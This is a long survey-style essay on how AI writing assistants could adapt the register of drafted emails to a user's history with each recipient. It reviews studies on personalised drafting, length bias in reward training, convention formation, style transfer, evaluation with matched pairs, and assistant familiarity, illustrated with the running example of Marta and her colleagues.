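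Everyone used Gemini first because the researchers worried that seeing PersonaMail's questions would improve people's later prompts. That worry suggests much of the benefit may come from the questions, which people could answer in any chat window, but the study didn't test this.

The ratings came from the writers themselves, most of them students or people early in their careers, and no recipient read the emails. This matters because, as the paper notes, Justin Kruger and colleagues found in 2005 that people overestimate how well their emails convey tone, since they hear their intended meaning as they read and the recipient doesn't.

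None of the 14 factors covers what the recipient already knows or has agreed to. Marta could mark Tom as a close colleague and get a breezy note, but she would still have to mention the supplier's phone call herself. Anchors also describe kinds of people, such as "Familiar Senior Academic Mentors". An anchor that Marta saved for Daniel in a normal week would be wrong after the quarrel unless she remembered to change it. If she usually apologised to him too much, the anchor would preserve that habit. The researchers also warn that a store of such answers would show whom a user fears or wants to impress, which a fraudster could use.

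### Learning a relationship from past mail

Marta's old emails to Tom show much about how she writes to him that she would struggle to describe. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tested whether models can imitate ordinary people's writing from a few samples. The models partly succeeded with news articles and emails but had trouble with the informal style of blogs and forums. Marta also writes differently to each person.

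Hong and Li (2026), in *Personalized Language Models for One-to-Many Private Communications*, built a system called TRACE that models each relationship separately. When an email arrives, TRACE predicts the reply its user would write to the sender. It starts from the user's general habits, represented by the 40 words they use most across all their replies.

It then looks for wording that the user favours with this contact. For each word, it takes the word's share of the replies to that contact and subtracts its average share in replies to others. If the difference is positive, it multiplies the difference by a weight:

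**weight = 1 + ln((1 + number of contacts) ÷ (1 + number of contacts the user has used the word with))**

Suppose Marta has four contacts. "Shout" makes up 0.5% of her words to Tom and none of her words to the others, a difference of 0.5 percentage points. She uses it with only one contact, so its weight is 1 + ln(5 ÷ 2), or about 1.92, and its score is 0.5 × 1.92 = 0.96. "Report" makes up 1.5% of her words to Tom and 1% of her words to the others, which is also a difference of 0.5 points, but she uses it with all four contacts, so its weight is 1 and its score is 0.5. TRACE keeps the 20 words with the highest scores.

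The next step forecasts how the user's style with this contact is changing. TRACE describes each past reply with 20 style measurements, fits a trend to the latest few replies (three in the main version) and extends it to the present. It then mixes the trend with the average of all past replies:

**forecast = (1 − ω) × average + ω × trend, where ω = 0.5 × e^(−g/3)**

Here *g* is the time since the last reply, measured in multiples of the usual gap between replies to that person. Suppose one measurement averages 0.6 in Marta's emails to Tom and the trend points to 0.3. Just after a reply, ω is 0.5 and the forecast is 0.45. After three of their usual gaps, ω falls to 0.18 and the forecast rises to about 0.54, because an old trend counts for less.

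A language model, GPT-5.6-terra, then writes a draft using these estimates, the incoming email and up to three past exchanges on similar topics. A revision policy decides whether to keep the draft, edit it lightly or start again, depending on the contact and how far the draft is from the forecast. When the user's real reply arrives, TRACE checks whether each revision brought the draft's style closer to that reply, and adjusts the policy.

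Hong and Li tested TRACE on the Enron emails. They chose eight users with 35 regular contacts in total and predicted the most recent fifth of each correspondence, 216 replies in all. Style error is the average squared difference between the predicted and real replies on the 20 measurements.

| What the model had | Style error |
|---|---|
| The incoming email and the names | 0.096 |
| The same, plus up to three past exchanges | 0.051 |
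| Full TRACE | 0.043 |

Showing the model some past exchanges produced about 86% of the total improvement. Hong and Li removed or altered the other parts one at a time to see what each contributed.

| Change to TRACE | Increase in style error |
|---|---|
| Leave out the user's 40 general words | 6.7% |
| Choose revisions at random | 2.3% |
| Don't revise | 1.8% |
| Use another contact's distinctive words | 0.9% |
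| Replace the forecast with a plain average | 0.4% |

None of these effects was statistically significant (the smallest adjusted p-value was 0.156). With eight users and five comparisons, no effect could reach the usual 5% threshold unless at least one change shifted the error in the same direction for every user. The parts may still help, but any benefit was too small or too uneven to detect with so few people.

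The forecast is still the least promising part. It predicted the style of the next reply slightly worse than a plain average of past replies did (an error of 0.0291 against 0.0279). If people's style with each other drifts steadily as they get to know each other, TRACE could not make use of that here. Some correspondences included replies on only six different days, and an apparent change in style may be a change of subject.

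Giving the model another contact's distinctive words made almost no difference, but the relationship may still matter. The model still had real emails to the right person, which probably contained whatever it could have learned from the correct word list. A better test would be to show the model Marta's emails to Ms Lindqvist when she is writing to Tom. Without such a test, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from learning how the user writes in general and how much from learning how they write to that person.

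Marta's past emails also don't show her quarrel with Daniel. From her emails to him, TRACE would learn that she uses first names and writes two-line messages, so it would suggest another two-line message that week. It could detect a change only after she had written to him more carefully a few times without its help.

TRACE also assumes that the replies it learns from are the user's own work. Once people start sending the assistant's drafts, this is true only if they rewrite the drafts substantially.

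### How much of a draft people change

*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) studied what people do with a draft that doesn't sound like them. In the study, 86 Japanese and 89 American employees wrote three emails in their own language to a supervisor they imagined having worked with for several years. One email asked for a favour, one disagreed with the supervisor, and one refused a task.

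Participants wrote the first email alone. For the other two, they could ask for an AI draft and edit it. One draft was direct and the other indirect and apologetic. In the favour scenario, the writer wants last-minute leave for a friend's wedding. The direct draft called missing the wedding "truly not an option for me", while the indirect one apologised for "this selfish request".

The researchers counted hedges, apologies, polite request forms and similar expressions, drawing partly on politeness theory. Without AI, the Japanese participants used more of them than the Americans did. The table shows how the number per 100 words changed when people used a draft.

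| | Direct draft | Apologetic draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese participants | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American participants | −0.53 | +4.90 |

People moved furthest from their usual style when the draft's style was foreign to them, which is almost inevitable given how little of the draft they changed. On average, 87% to 95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft. Japanese participants kept slightly less of the direct draft than of the apologetic one (87% against 90%), perhaps because being too blunt with a superior is riskier in Japan.

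Individual style also largely disappeared. In the researchers' statistical model, a gap of one of these expressions per 100 words between two people's unaided emails shrank to about 0.07 when both used a draft. Part of this shrinkage may be noise, since a single email is a rough measure of anyone's style. But *Moral Mazes* found the same loss of variety when models rewrote people's emails, although here people could have edited their own style back in.

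These shifts are probably larger than usual, because the researchers picked the situations and drafts with the strongest contrast in style. In practice, the language of the request would remove some of the mismatch. Drafts averaged 10.5 of these expressions per 100 words when the researchers prompted the models in Japanese, against 7.8 in English. The analysis also covers only people who asked for both drafts, which 97% of the Japanese participants did but only 64% of the Americans. Some of the Americans who declined said that writing for themselves felt more genuine.

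Nobody sent these emails, and the supervisor was imaginary. Marta would check a draft with the real Daniel in mind, and might notice a sentence he would dislike. Still, the experiment suggests it is risky to rely on the user to correct the register. This is also a problem for any system that learns from sent mail, because if the assistant writes nine-tenths of each email, it will mostly be learning its own style.

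### What the recipient thinks of it

A draft with the right tone can still cause trouble if the recipient learns that AI helped write it. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 399 people in all. Participants imagined working with a friend, John, on plans for a neighbourhood fair, which other people then praised or criticised. They read a message from John that thanked them, apologised, boasted or blamed them. Half of them saw a label saying that AI had helped to write parts of the message.

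In one experiment, readers rated how warm John seemed on a scale from 1 to 7.

| John's message | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label made John seem significantly less warm when he thanked or apologised. It made him seem slightly warmer when he boasted or blamed, but those differences could be chance. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that a label weakens a message as evidence about the sender's character, whether the message is kind or unkind. In the other experiment, readers judged a warm person clearly more likely than a cold person to send the unlabelled apology, but showed no clear preference for the labelled one.

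Most readers didn't think badly of John's motives. When asked why he had used AI, they mostly guessed that he needed help finding the words, that the subject was sensitive or that he was short of time. Only nine of the 145 coded reasons were about a lack of regard for the reader. But the label made him seem less competent (4.09 against 4.70).

ChatGPT had written all the messages, including the ones without a label, so readers found AI wording warm until they knew an AI had written it. Emails don't normally come with such a label, so a real recipient has to be told or guess. An email that doesn't sound like its sender may give the AI away, and after five years of Marta's short notes, Tom would be well placed to notice. But John is a character in a story, and people may judge a real friend more kindly or more harshly.

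People who have experienced this disagree about it. Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI for advice about communicating with others. A few thought it was insincere when other people did the same, and one said it was like "taking a shortcut in the process of building a relationship with me". Most saw it as a sign of effort. One woman was moved almost to tears when she discovered that her mother had been asking an AI how to talk to her.

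All the interviewees used AI this way themselves, which probably made them more tolerant. In formal relationships, such as those at work, they were happy for AI to write or polish the text because they wanted to be polite and avoid mistakes. With partners, friends and family, they preferred to take its ideas and use their own words. The mother in the example had asked for advice, and her daughter valued the trouble she had taken.

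Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, found much more anger in 131 public posts, videos and articles about AI in romantic relationships. People who used AI often argued that the feelings were theirs and it only helped with the words, but their partners frequently disagreed. One woman learned that her husband had used ChatGPT for every card he had given her and for months of apologies, and the most popular reply to her post said the lying was the worst part. Positive reactions were rare, although one wife who was annoyed at first decided that her husband's use of ChatGPT showed he cared. Another couple used ChatGPT together during an argument about chores, asking it to explain each of them to the other, so neither was hiding it.

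Wang and Luppi searched for phrases such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", so they were likely to find hidden use and complaints, and their sample can't show how common such reactions are. The interviews may have been so much more positive because most of the angry partners had received words they believed weren't their partner's own, while the interviewees mainly talked about advice.

Writers and recipients may also judge an AI-assisted message by different things. *PeerPen* (2026), a study of a tool that helps strangers write supportive replies in online mental health communities, found that writers felt a reply was their own if they had started and directed the writing, however much of the text the AI supplied, but a recipient can't see who directed it. Wang and Luppi cite an experiment by Fan, Liu and Pan (2026) in which greater AI involvement made intimate messages seem less authentic,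 and a brief disclosure only partly reversed this effect.

Marta's relationships are professional, so Ms Lindqvist probably wouldn't be offended if Marta had an assistant write to her. Marta's email to Daniel is a harder case because it is partly meant to repair things between them. She could ask an assistant whether to bring up the quarrel, and then write the email herself. If she sent the assistant's draft and he found out, she would have trouble defending the line "I wanted you to hear this from me today."

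## How can a model be trained and tested to fit its register to the history?

Marta could rewrite a draft that is too long for Tom or too stiff for Daniel, but Sakai and colleagues found that people keep most of a draft they are given. It would be better if the model chose a suitable register from the start. Researchers have trained models to use fewer words as shared history grows and have found ways to change a model's tone, but they have mostly studied the two separately.

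### Why training makes replies longer

A long email takes time to write and read, so people have a reason to be brief with someone who already knows the background. A language model doesn't have this reason, and although long replies require more computing from the company that runs it, this affects what the model writes only if developers account for it in training.

Training on human ratings usually has two stages. First, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to give the preferred answer a higher score. The standard formula is:

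**probability that raters prefer A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))**

An answer that scores one point higher than another should therefore win about 73% of comparisons. Developers then train the assistant to write answers that score highly. The formula has no penalty for length, so an extra paragraph is worth adding if it raises the score at all.

Longer answers often raise the reward. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained models on three collections of preferences. Answers to general questions grew from an average of 100 tokens to 230, and chat replies from 59 to 94. When the researchers compared only answers of similar length, 2% of the gain in reward remained for general questions, 27% for chat and 53% for technical questions.

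They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. For general questions, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for a model trained with the real reward model. In chat, the figures were 64% and 63%. AI judges made these comparisons and may favour long answers.

The raters had preferred longer answers only slightly more often than shorter ones, and the reward models exaggerated this preference. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the general-question data by length, the reward model no longer scored long answers higher, but it predicted the raters' choices with only 52.6% accuracy, barely better than chance. The problem has persisted with newer data. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a standard reward model's scores correlated with length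 at 0.53, and the proposed correction reduced this only to 0.47.

### Putting a price on words

The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for each word. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, explain why this often fails. Suppose a reply's quality runs from 0 to 1, the penalty is 0.002 per word, and replies to this request average 225 words. (These numbers are made up, apart from the 0.33, which the researchers chose.)

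| Reply | Quality | Words | Quality − 0.002 × words | Quality ÷ (1 + 0.33 × words ÷ average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.9 | 400 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Vague short answer | 0.5 | 50 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

With subtraction, the vague answer scores higher because short replies earn points regardless of quality. Li, Lou and colleagues use the formula in the last column, which gives a worthless reply zero, no matter how short it is. Comparing each reply's length with the average for the same request also allows long answers to hard questions. After ordinary training on human preferences, Qwen3-8B's replies on a chat benchmark grew from an average of 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With this formula they averaged 1,178, and the model scored slightly higher on the benchmark (92.8 against 90.6).

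A penalty can also change something the developers weren't watching. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, penalised length while training a small Llama model. Its replies got shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its multiple-choice results did not change. The researchers argue that the training pressure had moved from length to another feature that the reward model scored highly. Similarly, penalising formal wording might produce a model that sounds casual because it has stopped expressing uncertainty.

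Neither kind of penalty depends on history. A model trained this way would be as brief with Ms Lindqvist as with Tom.

### Rewarding the shortest message that works

Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, made the value of brevity depend on the listener. They trained a model, Gemma-3-12B, on simulated versions of the picture games that psychologists use:

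1. Choose four similar pictures for a speaker model and a listener model.
2. Pick one as the target and have the speaker write four descriptions of it, using the pictures and all previous turns.
3. Show each description to the listener, which also has the previous turns, and record which picture it chooses.
4. Find the shortest description that led to the right picture. Pair it, as the preferred one, with every description that was longer or that failed.
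5. Add one of the four descriptions, picked at random, to the history and go on to the next target.
6. After 20 turns, in which each picture has been the target five times, start a new game.
7. After hundreds of games, train the speaker to make the preferred description in each pair more likely than the other.

Suppose all four photographs show people flying kites, and the target is a man in a blue jacket. The speaker might produce these descriptions:

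| Description | Words | Listener's choice |
|---|---|---|
| "a man in a blue jacket flying a kite on a beach" | 12 | Right |
| "the man in the blue jacket" | 6 | Right |
| "blue jacket" | 2 | Right |
| "kite" | 1 | Wrong |

"Blue jacket" is the shortest description that worked, so this turn produces three pairs. It beats the first two descriptions because they are longer, and it beats "kite" because "kite" failed.

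The rule never compares a description with one from an earlier round. Messages get shorter over a game because the listener uses the history. In the first round, "blue jacket" might fail because another man is wearing a navy coat, but in the fourth it might work because the listener has learned which man it means. A fixed penalty per word can't capture this difference.

The researchers then had people play as listeners, with pictures the model had not seen in training. During a game, the speaker's messages became 41% shorter for photographs and 29% shorter for tangrams, while listeners' success rose by about 15% and 27%. By the last round, people responded faster to this speaker than to the versions that did not adapt. When asked, however, they had no clear preference between the speakers on photographs.

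Both parts of the rule, success and brevity, were necessary. A speaker trained only for success had more accurate listeners, but its messages were much longer and grew by another 7% during the game. When the speaker was trained only for brevity, an AI listener did little better than guessing on the photographs.

Vaduguru and colleagues point out that a model trained to be as efficient as possible might leave out things the other person needs to know. For example, it could persuade someone to buy a product in a few words by omitting the product's faults. How well the method works therefore depends on how success is defined.

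### Learning from television scripts

Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, used examples of people being brief instead of simulated games. They ran a program over 2,000 television scripts to find phrases that refer to the same thing. In an episode of *Frasier*, for example, Frasier mentions the Seattle Christmas parade and later calls it "the parade". The researchers made two main kinds of training pair from such examples:

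- For a later mention, the model should prefer "the parade" to the full name (about 11,100 pairs).
- For a first mention, it should prefer the full name to "the parade" (about 10,100 pairs).

Without the second kind, a model could learn to always use short names. Saying "the parade" to someone who has never heard of it would be a small case of false common ground. The researchers also trained the model to write a marker before anything it mentioned again, and the results were worse without the marker.

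The test was a game that was not part of the models' training. The speaker had to describe household objects, such as a dustpan, without naming them, and GPT-4o-mini guessed which one was meant. Over six rounds, Gemma's messages shrank by 26%, from 42 characters to 31, and Llama's by 14%, from 48 to 42, while accuracy rose. Unmodified models did not become more efficient in this way. People's messages shrank to 17 characters, but that figure leaves out the 35.5% of participants who kept changing their wording, probably because they had misunderstood the instructions.

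The training also helped with conversations about official documents, in which the model had to complete a reply. After training, Gemma referred to things at least as concisely as the human writer in 79% of cases, up from 72%. Its score on a test of general ability barely changed.

Prompts were less effective. When Hua and colleagues told four models to shorten their messages every round, the messages shrank, but three of the models kept changing their wording, which makes it harder for a partner to learn what a phrase means. Only detailed instructions about which words to keep solved both problems, and those instructions were specific to the game.

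The 41% and 26% reductions don't show which method is better, because they come from different games, one with human listeners and the other with an AI listener. Television scripts can teach a model that later mentions are usually shorter, but not whether a particular reader remembers the first one. A model following that pattern would still favour the short name "the awkward chapter" if Ms Lindqvist had last heard about it three months ago. Simulated games could teach a model to allow for forgetting, but only if the simulated listener sometimes forgot. In the experiments by Vaduguru and colleagues, it always had the full history.

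### Changing the tone

A model needs a description of the tone it should use, but people find tone hard to describe. Yang and Carpuat (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*, had the model write the description. The user supplies a text to rewrite and an example of the desired style. The model analyses the example using Biber's dimensions of register, describes its style, and rewrites the text to match. In a second version, the model describes how the example differs from the text it will rewrite.

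They tested both versions with a small Llama model on formal and informal sentences about entertainment and about family and relationships. The table shows how often a classifier judged the rewritten text to have the intended formality.

| Prompt | Entertainment, to formal | Entertainment, to informal | Family, to formal | Family, to informal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Imitate this example" | 48% | 87% | 55% | 82% |
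| Analyse the example | 35% | 71% | 42% | 65% |
| Analyse how the example differs from the text | 89% | 48% | 90% | 40% |

Simply asking the model to imitate the example worked well for making text informal, but it preserved the meaning less well than either kind of analysis, and the model often copied content from the example.

Comparing a formal text with an informal one worked better for making text formal, while analyzing one text alone worked better for making it informal. Many of the "formal" examples were formal only relative to the informal ones, so a model that looked at one alone often called it informal and made the text more casual. Comparing the two texts usually corrected this. The informal examples were full of slang and abbreviations, so the model didn't need a comparison to recognize them, and making one seems to have confused it.

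Marta's email to Daniel after the quarrel would cause the same difficulty. It is careful only compared with her usual emails to him, and a model might reasonably call it informal because it uses first names and contains "I wanted you to hear this from me today". Describing her tone with Daniel therefore requires her ordinary emails to him as a baseline, much as TRACE picks out Marta's distinctive words for Tom by comparing them with what she writes to others.

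The user can also supply samples of their own writing instead of a description. *Catch Me If You Can?* gave models five samples of a person's writing and a summary of what to say. A program trained to tell apart the Enron emails of 150 people then tried to identify whom the model was imitating. For GPT-4o, the right person was among the program's top five guesses 60% of the time, compared with 29% without samples and 80% for the person's own emails.

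Giving a model ten samples instead of two made little difference. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new email made the imitation worse. The average across three models fell from 69% to 36%, perhaps because emails on one topic show less of a person's range. The samples came from each person's emails regardless of recipient, so the study measured whether a model can imitate a person's general style, but not whether it can imitate how they write to a particular person.

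A third approach would change the model itself. Nieth and colleagues measure the distance between two collections of texts with maximum mean discrepancy. They suggest using this measure during instruction tuning to encourage a model to write in the full range of styles that people use, but they have not yet trained a model that way.

Developers would need to calculate the discrepancy between the assistant's emails and the user's separately for each kind of relationship. Suppose half of Marta's emails are formal ones to clients and half are casual ones to colleagues. An assistant that wrote casually to the clients and formally to the colleagues would produce the same mixture, so the overall discrepancy could be zero. Developers could probably collect enough emails from employees to managers, but not enough from employees who quarrelled with their manager last week.

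### Do shorter messages also get the tone right?

None of the picture and word games measures formality or framing, but some of the benefit might carry over. Brevity and informality often go together, as in Marta's note to Tom. A model trained on the pairs from television scripts also learns to distinguish what the reader has already heard about from what is new, which is part of framing.

But a rule that rewards the shortest successful message would make Marta's letter to Ms Lindqvist worse. If success means only that the client knows the new date, "Report now Friday" is enough, and training would remove the apology and the offer to send finished chapters early. Success would also have to include the client's reaction, which is much harder to simulate than a choice among four pictures. The AI judges in *Moral Mazes* disagreed even about whether mentioning a pay rise was tactful.

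The games also leave out most of what makes a relationship complicated. The players want the same result, neither has power over the other, and nobody has a grievance. In the games, more history nearly always makes a shorter message appropriate. A model that had learned this rule would write Daniel two lines in the week when he needed more, because he and Marta have years of history. The gains with references seem to be general, since training on television scripts improved the models' performance in a game and in conversations about documents. But there is no evidence yet that the gains extend to tone, and in cases like Daniel's the training might make the tone worse.

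### The same request with one fact changed

A tester can check whether a model's register follows the relationship by giving it the same request twice with one fact about the people involved changed. The model passes only if the register is right in both drafts. Chen and colleagues used paired scoring for the same reason when they tested how assistants handle agreements.

Suppose Marta asks an assistant, "Tell Daniel the report will be three days late." In one version, the assistant knows that she and Daniel have been joking all week, and in the other, that they quarrelled last week over a missed deadline. Most people would expect a casual message in the first case and a more careful one in the second. The table shows how some imaginary assistants would score on 100 such pairs.

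| Assistant | Drafts right, out of 200 | Pairs right, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Always casual | 100 (50%) | 0 |
| Always formal | 100 (50%) | 0 |
| Picks a register at random | About 100 (50%) | About 25 |
| Usually formal, but correctly casual in 40 pairs | 140 (70%) | 40 |
| Makes mistakes at random in 30% of drafts | About 140 (70%) | About 49 |

An always-casual assistant gets half the drafts right, even though its tone doesn't change after the quarrel. The last two assistants get the same number of drafts right but different numbers of pairs. If the share of correct drafts, *a*, is at least one half, the share of correct pairs can be anything from 2*a* − 1 to *a*. When 70% of drafts are correct, between 40% and 70% of pairs are, so the draft score alone is a poor guide to whether a model is responding to the relationship.

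Formality, repetition and framing each need their own pairs, because a model may get one right and another wrong.

| | Fact that changes | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | Marta and Daniel are joking, or have just quarrelled | A casual line or two | Full sentences and an explanation |
| Repetition | Tom heard the supplier's call, or was on holiday | The new date only | The old date and the cause as well |
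| Framing | Ms Lindqvist has accepted Friday, or hasn't replied | Treats Friday as settled | Proposes Friday |

Some pairs should change a fact that doesn't matter, such as which floor Daniel's office is on. A model that rewrites its message whenever the prompt changes would fail these. Testers could also supply the same fact in different ways, by stating it, including old emails that imply it, or leaving it for the memory system to retrieve. If a model passes only when the fact is stated, the problem is finding the information, not adjusting the wording.

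The pairs mainly test whether the register moves in the right direction. An assistant that answered the quarrel with "Dear Mr" and three apologies might pass, although Daniel would find that reply bizarre. Catching this requires judging each draft.

### Who decides which register is right?

People often disagree about tone. Annotators of the Enron emails disagreed far more when choosing among four grades of formality than when choosing between two. Asking raters which of two situations calls for the more formal message is therefore more reliable than asking how formal each message should be. When raters are split on a pair, testers can leave it out or accept either register, as Sijan and colleagues did when native speakers of Bangla accepted two pronouns.

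Disagreement between annotators also limits how high a score can be and still be meaningful. If two annotators agree on 85.7% of emails, as the Enron annotators did with two labels, and their disagreements are independent from one email to the next, they will agree on both emails in a pair about 73% of the time (0.857 × 0.857). A model that scored 75% might be doing as well as these labels can measure. It would help to have people write messages for the same pairs and to publish their scores next to the model's.

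AI judges cost less than human judges, but they can give high scores to replies that only seem familiar with the user. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) told a model to act as if it knew the user well, without giving it any information about the user. An AI judge of personalization gave these replies an average score of 1.78, compared with 0.81 for ordinary replies.

Their benchmark removes this advantage by making users' preferences random. In one run, users who write enthusiastically might prefer persuasive replies, and in another they might dislike them. The reward for a reply is:

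**reward = sum over all traits of (how much the user wants the trait × how strongly the judge finds it in the reply)**

Suppose the judge is biased and gives every reply 8 for persuasiveness. Users are equally likely to want persuasion (+1) or dislike it (−1), so the reward is equally likely to be 8 or −8 and averages zero. Any model that ignores the user therefore has an expected reward of zero and wins half its comparisons with another such model, however biased the judge is.

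The best method that Spohn and colleagues tested on this benchmark used a classifier to read the user's earlier messages and choose a style instruction for the model. With Qwen-3.5-27B, the personalized model beat the unpersonalized one 1.79 times for every loss. This rose to 2.88 when the researchers supplied the correct style, so most of the difficulty was in working out what the user wanted. The personalized models did somewhat worse on tests of knowledge and age bias.

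Random preferences would be a poor test of emails to clients and managers, because these emails have real conventions that a model should know. Matched pairs keep the conventions and still give no credit to a model with only one tone. A judge's own taste could still affect the result, since one that likes courteous prose might reject good casual drafts. To reduce this risk, the judge could match the two drafts to the two situations. A general liking for courtesy wouldn't help it do this, and if the drafts were nearly identical, it could only guess.

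Some features can be tested without a judge of tone. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Personalization via Semantic Constraint Verification*, check replies with a model that decides whether one statement follows from another. They report that the method agrees closely with human annotators and runs up to 2,100 times as fast as AI judges. It seems well suited to framing, where a tester could check whether a draft implies that Ms Lindqvist has agreed to Friday. It is less suited to deciding whether "Hi Daniel" is too breezy.

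The simplest alternative is to compare the draft with what the person wrote, as Hong and Li did with TRACE. But Marta could have told Tom about the delay in many ways, and a different draft may be just as good as hers. Testers can allow for this by collecting several human replies to the same message and measuring how much they differ from one another. If the draft differs from those replies no more than they differ from one another, it has the best result this comparison can measure.

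Human replies are not always good examples either. In Vaduguru and colleagues' games between people, nine of the 30 speakers describing photographs and six of the 12 describing tangrams kept changing their wording, and their listeners took longer to respond. Ordinary requests to an assistant usually have no human reply to compare with, because the user only reads the answers.

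## How familiar should an assistant be with its user?

When Marta writes to Tom, she has five years of notes to go by. How an assistant should talk to Marta is less clear, because people disagree about what kind of relationship a person and a program can have. Some researchers want assistants to adapt to each user much as a colleague would, while others worry about what a familiar manner leads people to believe.

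We can test both views on one case. Suppose the assistant helped Marta plan Christmas dinner for seven last year. This July her father dies, and she asks it to help with the funeral notice. She doesn't use it again until November, when she writes, "Can you plan Christmas dinner for six?" Its memory has an entry about the death. The assistant could open with sympathy. It could leave her father out of the reply, taking care not to suggest that he carve. Or it could answer as though Marta had never told it anything.

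### The case for adapting

*Humans Linguistically Align to their Conversational Partners, and Language Models Should Too* (Ostrand and Berger, 2024) argues that developers should build models that adapt to each user's language. Listeners constantly predict what a partner will say from what they know about that person and about similar people. They find unexpected remarks, such as a child talking about drinking wine, harder to process. People form expectations about computers too. In the studies the paper reviews, users of systems that matched their language reported more engagement and less mental effort, and they thought the systems more competent and the systems' answers more accurate.

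Ostrand and Berger want the software to keep a profile of each user's language and the model to match it. Someone who writes only simple sentences like "I like tea" should not get a reply about an astringent tisane. The model should gradually adopt the user's words and level of formality over many exchanges instead of copying the latest message. The profile would cover only abstract features of language. Ostrand and Berger warn that wider personalization could threaten privacy and make users dependent or too trusting.

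Most of their evidence comes from older chatbots and spoken dialogue systems, and they acknowledge that almost nobody had studied this with large language models. The finding about accuracy also suggests a risk, since a system that only sounds like Marta may get more trust than its answers deserve.

Later work on language models gives the proposal mixed support. Blevins and colleagues found that models already match the length and wording of a partner's messages, so Ostrand and Berger's premise that models don't adapt was too strong. But GPT-5's partners in the tangram games did little better when it wrote more like a person, so matching a partner's style seems easier than achieving the understanding it suggests.

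Marta writes briefly and plainly, so a language profile would help the assistant give her a brief, plain menu for the dinner. Gradual convergence would also help, because her last messages in July were about a funeral notice, and an assistant that copied their tone would sound too solemn for a turkey dinner. But the profile wouldn't include her father's death, so this proposal doesn't settle whether to mention it.

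### Remembering too much or too little

The philosophers Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context*, ask for more than a matching style. They list eleven things an assistant should do to handle context as people expect. Those that bear most directly on shared history are:

- keep track of what the conversation has made common ground, and keep the common ground of different conversations separate;
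- work out or ask about the intended audience and register;
- point out misunderstandings and ask the user to resolve them;
- let users ask what the model takes the context to be, so that they can correct it;
- use information from earlier conversations, within the limits of privacy.

An assistant that carries information between conversations can easily mix those conversations up. Sterken and Kirkpatrick compare this to context collapse, in which separate audiences with different expectations merge into one. Their example is the civil rights activist Stokely Carmichael, who spoke differently to Black and white audiences until radio and television brought the same speech to both. He could no longer adjust to each, and settled on the style he used with Black audiences. An assistant can similarly merge different sides of one user's life. Someone who has discussed philosophy with an AI companion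 might find philosophical references in its holiday advice.

An assistant can also remember too little. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and when a conversation outgrows the window, the earliest parts drop out. The model may then repeat itself or recommend a repair that conflicts with one it suggested an hour earlier. Developers can enlarge the window, which costs more and doesn't help the model identify what matters, or use summaries and retrieval, which can lose or miss details. All three methods also increase the risk of context collapse because they give the model more past text.

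Sterken and Kirkpatrick reach this dilemma by argument, without running an experiment, but the over-personalization tests support it.

They also object that developers train one personality for everybody. A professor can joke at a conference dinner and be formal in the keynote, but a model sounds equally corporate everywhere. Some of this is out of date. They wrote that users couldn't get a model to be sarcastic without tricking it into breaking its rules, but the models tested by Trhlik and colleagues wrote casually as soon as the prompt named a casual genre. Their remedy is still useful. When the signals conflict, the model should ask a question such as "Can I relax formality?" If a user asks for a formal but casual apology to a boss who is also a close friend, the model should ask whether the formality or the casual tone matters more.

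These criteria conflict for Marta's dinner. Using what she said in earlier conversations means taking her father's death into account, while keeping conversations separate means planning the menu without considering the funeral. A family dinner is harder to separate from a death in the family than philosophy is from a holiday. Asking her doesn't help either, because "Shall I take your father's death into account?" already brings it up.

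### What a familiar tone implies

When two friends meet after several months, each expects the other to have forgotten some of what they said. Marta can't judge how much an assistant remembers. It may have her exact words from July, a one-line summary or nothing, depending on her settings and on what the software retrieves that day. The exchange is also one-sided, because she told it about her father and it has no family to tell her about.

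Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, note that people may share more with an AI they regard as a friend, although the information goes to the company that operates it. An assistant's friendly manner can therefore affect users' privacy even when nothing it says is harmful.

Some familiar phrases are also false. "I've been thinking of you since July" would claim months of concern when the assistant did nothing about Marta in that time. "How is the family coping?" doesn't state anything untrue, but it presumes that she has accepted the assistant as someone who may ask. In Brown and Gilman's account, the offer of a familiar pronoun comes best from the older or more powerful person, but it isn't clear whether Marta or the assistant has that standing. The assistant can follow if Marta uses a familiar tone first, whereas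 using one before she does would force her to play along or rebuff it.

Developers sometimes decide how familiar an assistant should be. TechRadar's *View your relationship to the user as one of equals* takes its title from an instruction that OpenAI wrote for a persona. Such an instruction can remove deference from a model's tone, but the history between the model and the user remains unequal.

Familiarity is also hard to withdraw, as Brown and Gilman found with pronouns. Kadambi and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly a third of Americans reported an intimate or romantic relationship with an AI system, and many described distress when its behaviour changed. Such changes are inevitable because companies regularly replace their models. This evidence concerns close attachments, though, and may not apply to someone who uses an assistant for menus and reports.

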